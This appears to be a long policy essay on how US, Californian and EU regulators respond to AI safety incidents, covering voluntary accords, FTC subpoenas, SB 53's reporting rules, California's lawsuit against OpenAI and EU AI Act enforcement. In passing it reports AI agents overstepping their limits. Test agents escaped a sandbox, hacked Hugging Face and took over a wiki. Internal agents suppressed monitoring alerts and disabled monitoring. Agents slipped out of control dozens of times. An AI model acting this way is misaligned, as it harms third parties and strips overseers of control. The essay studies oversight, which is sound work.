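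Trump signed the accord along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg said the companies' leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before, the Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

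Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, and it names nobody to enforce them. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

In October, the administration set up a task force to put the accord into practice. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who also heads the FTC, is one of three vice chairs. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15. The charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task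 force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies and agreed on these, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
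|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Deadlines make the promises easier to check, since anyone can find out on January 1 whether a company has announced its plan. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone outside it knowing whether its controls work. The companies will also only "aim" to hold the board meeting, in the White House's words quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

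Trump also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", but none of the four steps gives them a way to do that. Each company hires its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. The nuclear utilities, by contrast, shared evaluators and heard each other's grades. An AI equivalent is possible. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

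Critics wanted more than voluntary steps. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and changes to the race among developers could reduce the risks. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and Amodei said that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

### The FTC investigation

The FTC had opened its investigation during the summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Ruberry (2026) calls it the first major American regulatory action after the incidents in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

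The FTC relies on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit the definition of unfairness well, because the immediate victim was another company and the agent was in a test. Deception may be easier to prove. If a developer told customers that its safeguards were reliable while its staff knew of serious flaws in them, the FTC could call the statement deceptive even if nobody was hurt.

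On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC requested documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also requested marketing materials, which would help it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

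The FTC also planned to make top executives testify. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

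The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually seeks an order requiring the company to change its behavior, and can fine the company if it later breaks the order. Many of these orders last 20 years. The most likely bad outcome for OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore long supervision, with penalties for violating the order.

The investigation could also make the accord more enforceable than it looks. If a company announces a plan for safety controls, advertises its models as safe and then ignores the plan, the FTC might treat the announcement as deceptive. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer a vague plan. The announced terms don't require companies to publish the internal standards due in January, so outsiders may have little to check a company's conduct against.

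The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organizations. If it asks outside auditors and evaluators for their findings, companies may give them less access or want blander reports. The FTC could promise, as the EPA does for environmental audits, not to ask for these findings routinely, and still demand the underlying records when it suspects a serious violation.

### Two readings of the subpoenas

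Someone who favors reintegrative enforcement could say that OpenAI and Anthropic became targets because they were candid. Both had published accounts of their own failures, and the FTC subpoenaed both in October. According to Duball, a legal advocacy group and a law firm have also brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, under a California computer fraud law. Neither company could earn a reduced penalty by coming forward, because the federal government had no AI equivalent of EPA's Audit Policy. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude it's safer not to look for such incidents, or not to write them down.

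This reading has problems. The FTC was investigating other AI companies too, so keeping quiet didn't guarantee that a company would avoid investigation. The agency opened its investigation in the summer, which could have been before or after OpenAI's post. Hiding a known weakness may itself be deceptive, so a company that keeps quiet takes on a second legal risk.

The opposite reading is that the government needed to compel companies because they had disclosed too little, too late. The wiki is the best example. Moody's account suggests that OpenAI knew about it when it published its July post on Hugging Face, but the public didn't hear about it until September. Hugging Face could have disclosed the break-in to its own systems, so OpenAI couldn't count on keeping that secret. The owner of an old wiki was much less likely to trace strange edits to OpenAI. Two cases from one company are weak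 evidence, but they are what we would expect if companies disclosed only what would come out anyway.

Reporters also revealed facts that OpenAI had more reason to hide. On the day Brockman signed the accord, The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach. Emails seen by the newspaper described executives pressing for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. The emails are similar to the chat message in Larkfield's case, which an official at a friendly meeting would never hear about. They suggest that OpenAI's own account was incomplete. But the newspaper published its story two weeks before the FTC sent its subpoenas, so the emails can't show that subpoenas are a good way to complete that account.

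Anthropic's disclosures are harder to explain as a response to pressure. Unless the organizations its models entered had already noticed, Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents secret. It may have expected the cases to leak, or thought that publishing them would strengthen its reputation for caution just before it sold shares. Even so, its disclosure of the four incidents is the best evidence so far that a developer will report its own serious failures when the law doesn't require it to.

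The second reading fits what happened before October somewhat better, at least at OpenAI. The first is mainly a prediction about what companies will do next. Both could be right, since the FTC might learn a lot about past incidents and also discourage companies from recording new ones.

### Disclosure since October

There is no public evidence so far that companies have disclosed more or less since the subpoenas. Less than two months had passed by early December, and nobody outside the companies has a count of incidents to compare with the number they report.

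The task force had its first case almost immediately, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In the same week, according to Stan, the task force's leaders warned all the companies against reporting late, fixing problems inadequately or failing to take responsibility. One leader, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems.

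This warning will make the effect of the subpoenas hard to measure, because the companies received both within days of each other. If they report more incidents next year, supporters of the FTC will credit the subpoenas, and supporters of the task force will credit the warning or the new reporting system. A better test would be to look at the kinds of incidents each company reports. If the subpoenas discourage disclosure, companies should report fewer failures that only they know about, while victims and outside researchers find as many as before.

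The companies still discuss some dangerous matters with the government. At the December meeting, they and the task force repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography pose no "immediate and widespread threat". But a company that finds a weakness in a widely used code can present it as an achievement, so its willingness to discuss such a discovery is weak evidence that it would admit to skipping a security check.

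### Where the responses fall among the four styles

In September, the White House's approach was closest to tolerant enforcement. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the accord did not require any company to account for what had gone wrong.

He had reason to expect support for a firmer message. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Parker's compliance trap therefore seems unlikely here, since it arises when regulators condemn conduct that the public doesn't think is wrong. The companies also needed the president, who was defending their data centers against local opposition, so his disapproval would probably have influenced them.

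Political ties are one possible explanation for the mild tone. The Straits Times reports that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. Scholz listed the hope of political help among the things that make evasion attractive. But the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI two weeks after Brockman signed the accord, so any help the company could expect had limits.

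The task force's October warning was firmer because it condemned particular conduct, such as reporting late. A reintegrative regulator would also tie the repairs to each company's own failure, but the December deadlines are the same for all six companies. Nvidia and OpenAI both have to hire an auditor, and hiring one won't make OpenAI answer for the ignored warnings.

The FTC's approach is adversarial but isn't clearly stigmatizing. The agency has made long document demands and required sworn testimony, which could lead to a lawsuit, but it has said little about the companies' character. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, from CBS News, reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and declined to comment further. When Ferguson said that companies shouldn't release AI systems that aren't safe, he was criticizing a product more than the people who make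 it. Headlines about "rogue" AI may have hurt the companies' reputations more than anything officials said.

Neither response offered a clear way back to good standing. Under the accord, the companies never lost it. The FTC may close its investigation, settle or sue, but it hasn't published a list of repairs that would persuade it to stop. Any resulting order could keep a company under supervision for 20 years, long after the people responsible had left.

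Ferguson could connect the two, because he is vice chair of the task force and runs the FTC. If he told companies that prompt reports and real repairs would count in their favor at the FTC, the result would resemble an enforcement pyramid, with the task force near the base and the FTC higher up. His double role could also discourage companies from reporting. Pilots had a similar worry about reporting to the FAA until NASA began collecting the reports. A developer that uses Michael's reporting system will send its account to a task force whose vice chair is already investigating the industry. Unless the task force limits how the FTC can use these reports, the company's lawyers will review each one as potential evidence.

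## California's frontier AI law in its first year

Developers can choose whether to warn the federal task force about an incident, but California has required them to report some incidents since January 1, 2026. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law also makes large developers publish their own safety rules and follow them, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't.

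### Who has to comply

The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. Smaller developers covered by the law must also report serious incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they fail to report, because its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

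A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

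The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company treats a model as dangerous, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of models that its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a reason.

When a large developer releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of the risk assessments its framework called for, with the results. If Larkfield had been large enough and had put its power-grid test in its framework, a careful reader could have noticed the missing result on launch day, rather than Larkfield's own engineer noticing it seven weeks later.

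### Why the Hugging Face breach didn't count

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law lists four kinds of incident:

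| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a person dies or is hurt | No reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
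| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Less clear |

The fourth kind is harder to judge because it doesn't require an injury. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. The better argument for the state's position is that the models escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which isn't obviously deception of OpenAI.

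Other cases may fit the fourth kind better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The public can't find out whether the company also reported this to the Office of Emergency Services, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The office will publish its first annual summary in 2027, but CalMatters points out that it will be anonymized, so readers won't learn which models were involved.

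Legislators narrowed the definitions late in the bill's passage. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. As a result, the law collects few reports of near misses. According to Mission Local, it also didn't cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over.

Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated". But the annual review that the law assigns to the state's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers. Legislators would have to amend the law to change what counts as an incident.

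### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed the law and was the first major developer to call for changes to it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information.

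This would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt. It might not cover the agents' edits to the wiki, since those pages were public. A definition that included any unauthorized use of someone else's computers would cover both.

A reintegrative regulator would see the request as a good sign, because OpenAI had just failed and was proposing a rule against the same failure. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to make the request. It had already disclosed the break-in, so a new duty would mostly expose failures its rivals hadn't mentioned. It also needed goodwill in Sacramento when it made the request, three months before the state sued it. These motives make the request weak evidence of remorse, though they don't make the proposal itself any worse.

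### Trust but verify

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) explains the thinking behind SB 53. Governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, but waiting could leave society exposed. The state therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The approach first appeared in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

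The design resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no regulator approves the rules that companies write. Large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months. The office reviews these summaries and the reports it receives, but SB 53 doesn't give it power to inspect a company or rerun a test.

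The law also leaves out most of the enforcement pyramid. It relies on trust in companies at the bottom and lets the attorney general sue for a penalty higher up, with no warnings, repair plans or suspensions in between. An attorney general could still start with a phone call or a meeting, and a court must match the penalty to the severity of the violation. But the law has no provision for how a company can regain good standing.

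SB 53 has no safe harbor either. If Larkfield skipped a test required by its framework, it would be breaking the law but wouldn't have to tell anyone, since a skipped test isn't a critical safety incident. A company that reported the lapse anyway would have no guarantee of a lower penalty. It would also have to worry about who else might read its report. The law lets state officials forward reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government, including the FTC, and doesn't prevent anyone from using them as evidence against the company.

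Few people have expertise in this field. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI. The office needs such people, but it will probably have to recruit from the same small group as the companies it oversees, which is one of the conditions that make regulatory capture more likely.

### Whether vague promises pay

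Suppose Larkfield's lawyers can write in its framework either that staff will test every model for its ability to help an amateur attack a power company, or that staff will conduct appropriate cybersecurity testing. If staff skip the test, they clearly violate the first version, but under the second the lawyers can argue that testing wasn't appropriate for such a minor update. A company that cares only about legal risk will choose the second version.

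The first public complaint under the law concerned wording of this kind. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

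OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The company said the model needed the extra safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have fixed unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", Fortune reported.

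The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it doesn't appear to have announced any action on the complaint since. We don't know whether OpenAI broke the law. But if a company can avoid a finding by pointing to its own unclear drafting, other companies will learn to draft unclearly.

Companies also have reasons to make their frameworks specific. Customers and prospective employees can compare frameworks, and one that commits to nothing is embarrassing. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't safely imply that it runs tests it doesn't, though it has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than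 detailed rules can.

So far, developers seem to face pressure to weaken their promises. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models came close to certain red lines. Competition alone could explain this. But SB 53 gives companies another reason to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking promises and lets them withdraw those promises.

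Courts could address vague frameworks by reading any ambiguity against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts. The state could also require specific tests in a few areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave the rest to the companies. Or it could let the Office of Emergency Services return a vague framework for revision, which would bring the law closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

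### Eight minutes of sales

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The legislative analysis shows that an amendment cut it from $10 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, so $1 million is about eight minutes of sales.

Suppose a company of that size skips a test and launches a model nine days early, which raises its sales over those days by 1 percent, or about $17 million. Even if only a tenth of that is profit, the company gains $1.7 million, which is more than the maximum penalty for one violation. If the state has a 10 percent chance of finding out, the expected penalty is at most $100,000.

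The total could be larger, because the law doesn't say how to count violations and no court has decided. If a court treated each day Larkfield sold the untested model as a separate violation, the company could face $49 million in penalties for the seven weeks before the engineer noticed.

The other consequences of a finding would probably harm a large developer more than the penalty. The FTC could cite the finding as evidence that the company had deceived its customers, and people suing over a breach could use it to argue that the company was careless. A company preparing to sell shares would have to explain it to investors. Business customers with sensitive data might leave, as might researchers who had trusted the framework. These consequences could deter a violation that the penalty alone would not.

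But lawsuits also discourage reports. In the worked example on pollution, a firm stayed silent even when the regulator waived the whole fine, because it feared other liability. Under SB 53, a company that hides a reportable incident risks a $1 million penalty if the state finds out. If reporting the incident could cost the company $20 million in lawsuits, that penalty is far too small to make it report.

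### Protection for employees

When outsiders can't see inside a company, its employees are the most likely source of information about a violation. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses.

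This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Larkfield's head of safety would qualify, but the engineer who found the gap while preparing a quarterly summary might not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. Late amendments removed SB 53's protection for contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that these amendments also weakened safeguards critics had sought.

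Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act, but it doesn't mention journalists. An employee who gave a newspaper emails like the ones about OpenAI's hurried testing couldn't rely on SB 53.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California brought its main enforcement action against a frontier developer under older laws. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and on November 16 he sued OpenAI (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

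Bonta alleges that the breach was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. That could violate SB 53 too if its published framework included those policies.

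The older laws offer the state more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for a penalty. Under the unfair competition law, Bonta is seeking a court order to change how OpenAI operates. He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Boone. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the penalty for each violation is $2,500 per defendant, much smaller than under SB 53. The state would need 400 violations by one defendant to reach $1 million, which is plausible if the court counts misleading statements customer by customer.

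The most striking allegation is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Before the lawsuit, the public knew of only a few such cases. If the figure is right, it supports the adversarial prediction that companies disclose serious facts under compulsion, since it emerged during an investigation and apparently not through SB 53. But we don't know how serious most of these cases were. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden website might count the same as one that broke into a company.

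Compulsion also had limits. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A supporter of reintegrative enforcement could reply that lawyers were bound to withhold details from an office preparing to sue. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive, saying it has published technical and independent reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office. It also says he is singling it out in the lawsuit for a problem every major developer has found.

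Bonta's approach is closer to stigmatizing than the FTC's is. He blames the breach on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety, and he titled his announcement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). But a court order that listed the required changes would give OpenAI a clearer route back to good standing than SB 53 does.

Other companies will want to know why California sued only OpenAI when Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. If the reason is that OpenAI withheld information, they have a strong incentive to cooperate. But the reason could also be that OpenAI's breach was the first and most famous, or that 15 states had already demanded answers from the company in August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta could make the incentive clearer by explaining what Anthropic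 and Meta did right.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed laws with a similar structure, and New York's is stricter in some respects. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic makes $3 million in sales in about 23 minutes, but the higher penalty for repeat violations at least adds a step to the enforcement pyramid.

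The dedicated office may matter more than the fines, because staff who see the same few developers every year could build the relationships that reintegrative enforcement needs. California divides the work between a disaster agency, which reads reports, and the attorney general, who files lawsuits.

### Auditors

SB 53 doesn't require outside auditors. An earlier bill by the same sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required them, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In July 2026, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

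An auditor with access to Larkfield's test records would be much more likely to find the missing test than an official who reads the company's published summaries. The White House accord doesn't penalize a company that fails to hire the auditor it promised, but SB 53 could. The law requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company that wrote the audit into its framework would have to carry it out, and Bonta could sue if it didn't.

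## The EU AI Office's first months of enforcement

California's law gives the state few options between trusting a developer and suing it. The European Union's AI Act provides most of the missing options. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to question companies that make general-purpose models, test the models, order fixes, impose fines and take models off the European market. Its AI Office does most of this work. For a year before August 2026, the office supervised the same companies but could not penalize them. Europe has therefore come the closest so far to a trial of responsive regulation on frontier AI developers.

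### From a letter to a recall

The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. With some exceptions for open-source models, these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the Future of Life Institute, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

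The Commission's powers line up roughly with the enforcement pyramid, from mildest to most severe:

| What the Commission can do | Nearest step on the pyramid |
|---|---|
| Talk to the company informally | Persuasion |
| Request information (Article 91) | Warning letter |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Inspection, which can inform any step |
| Hold a structured dialogue and make the company's commitments binding (Article 93) | Agreed repair plan |
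| Order the company to comply or reduce a risk (Article 93) | Compulsory repair plan |
| Fine the company (Article 101) | Civil penalty |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Suspension or loss of a license |

The Commission's powers fit this framework only loosely. It can send a request for information to a company that has done nothing wrong, and it can't prosecute anyone. Developers also don't need a license to release a model, so officials have to take a model off the market rather than deny it entry.

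A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that turnover was below €500 million. Three percent of a year's sales is about 11 days of sales, whereas California's maximum penalty is about eight minutes of sales for Anthropic. But using the previous year's turnover favors companies that are growing fast. If a developer's sales have grown tenfold in a year, the maximum fine is only about one day of its current sales.

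California's officials most lack the power to evaluate models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out a procedure that lets officials demand a model's weights and source code, and all the access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. If Larkfield had skipped its power-grid test, the Commission could run the test itself. That wouldn't reveal who had told the staff to skip it, but the Commission can also interview employees, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

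If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can skip the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid and order temporary measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens a formal case. This partly separates protecting the public from assigning blame. But officials still need initial evidence that the company broke the Act, and a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a rule.

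Companies also have a clearer way back to good standing than under the FTC's powers or SB 53. If officials open a case and find no grounds for a fine, they must close it with a formal decision. They can reopen it if the company breaks its binding commitments or is found to have given misleading information, which is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to forgive but never forget. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a violation ends. Each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years, so a company that hides a skipped test still risks a fine years after releasing the model.

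### A year without penalties

Developers' duties under the Act began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2, 2025 comply.

During that year, the Commission encouraged developers to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. In guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission offered signatories "increased trust" and said it would focus on whether they followed the code.

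In its published answers about the code, the Commission went further and said that if signatories didn't carry out every commitment immediately, it would assume they were acting in good faith and work with them toward full compliance. Companies that didn't sign would have to demonstrate compliance another way, and could expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so this description reflects the providers' perspective.

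Cooperation of this kind can lead a regulator to tolerate noncompliance, and some evidence suggests that it did. Publishing a summary of training data is one of the Act's simpler duties, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none. The later deadline for older models may excuse some of them. But if cooperation didn't get companies to publish these summaries, it probably didn't get them to do much that was harder and less visible.

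The Commission also planned to rely during the year on alerts about dangerous models from an independent panel of scientists, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But at the end of July 2026, the panel had only "recently held its first meeting", according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). It can therefore have given little warning before the year ended.

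### Meta and xAI

Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both choices were legal because the code is voluntary, but the Act still applies to both companies. Under the Commission's stated policy, Meta should have faced more questions on every subject, and xAI on transparency and copyright.

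There isn't enough public information to tell whether they did. The Commission didn't name the companies it wrote to in August 2026, and Meta didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission had opened an investigation of the social network X in January over xAI's chatbot, Grok, but under a different EU law. That case is therefore little evidence of how officials treat a company that signed only part of the code.

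From what is known, a developer's conduct seems to have mattered more than whether it had signed the code. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal inquiries. She said some developers received no request because officials had been in close dialogue with them. OpenAI signed the whole code and still came under investigation later.

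This is a sensible way to choose. Signing adds little burden for a company, because the Act binds it either way, while ignoring an official's email is at least a small sign of how the company will behave. The Commission justifies questioning non-signatories more by saying that it knows less about how they comply. Meta might still see the extra letters as punishment for its refusal to sign, much as Dutch firms perceived more coercion than food inspectors intended.

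### The "simple" requests of August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler. Early accounts differ on who received them. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and some developers of the most advanced models about safety. Both accounts can be correct if the safety questions went to a smaller group, which is supported by Mätzler's report that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

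Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These are good questions for finding out whether a company has a working safety system. They are less likely to uncover a particular failure, because a company can describe its testing procedure accurately without mentioning a launch where staff ignored it.

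Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. To compel an answer, the Commission must adopt a formal decision. The AI Act draws this distinction less clearly. It allows fines both for failing to comply with a request and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusal alone is punishable. Euractiv, however, reports that the Commission would send a second request before considering a fine. Probably the law permits a fine after the first letter, but officials intend to wait. To get access to a model for evaluation, the Commission must adopt a formal decision that sets a deadline and the technical terms.

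The maximum fine for a false answer is the same as for breaking the Act's safety rules. Even so, a company might save money by lying. Suppose Larkfield skipped a test, and the Commission asks whether it ran them all. The Commission would fine it €20 million for skipping the test and another €20 million for lying about it. If Larkfield admits the lapse, it pays €20 million. If it lies and has a 25 percent chance of being caught and fined the full €40 million, it pays €10 million on average. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth only if the chance of being caught is at least 50 percent. If the Commission halved the fine for companies that answered honestly, 25 percent would be enough. The Act's rules on fines don't guarantee such a discount, although they let officials set a lower fine.

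### Who told the Commission

*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. If the Commission had learned of the Hugging Face breach from OpenAI's blog post, as the public did, that would have been a serious failure of the cooperative year.

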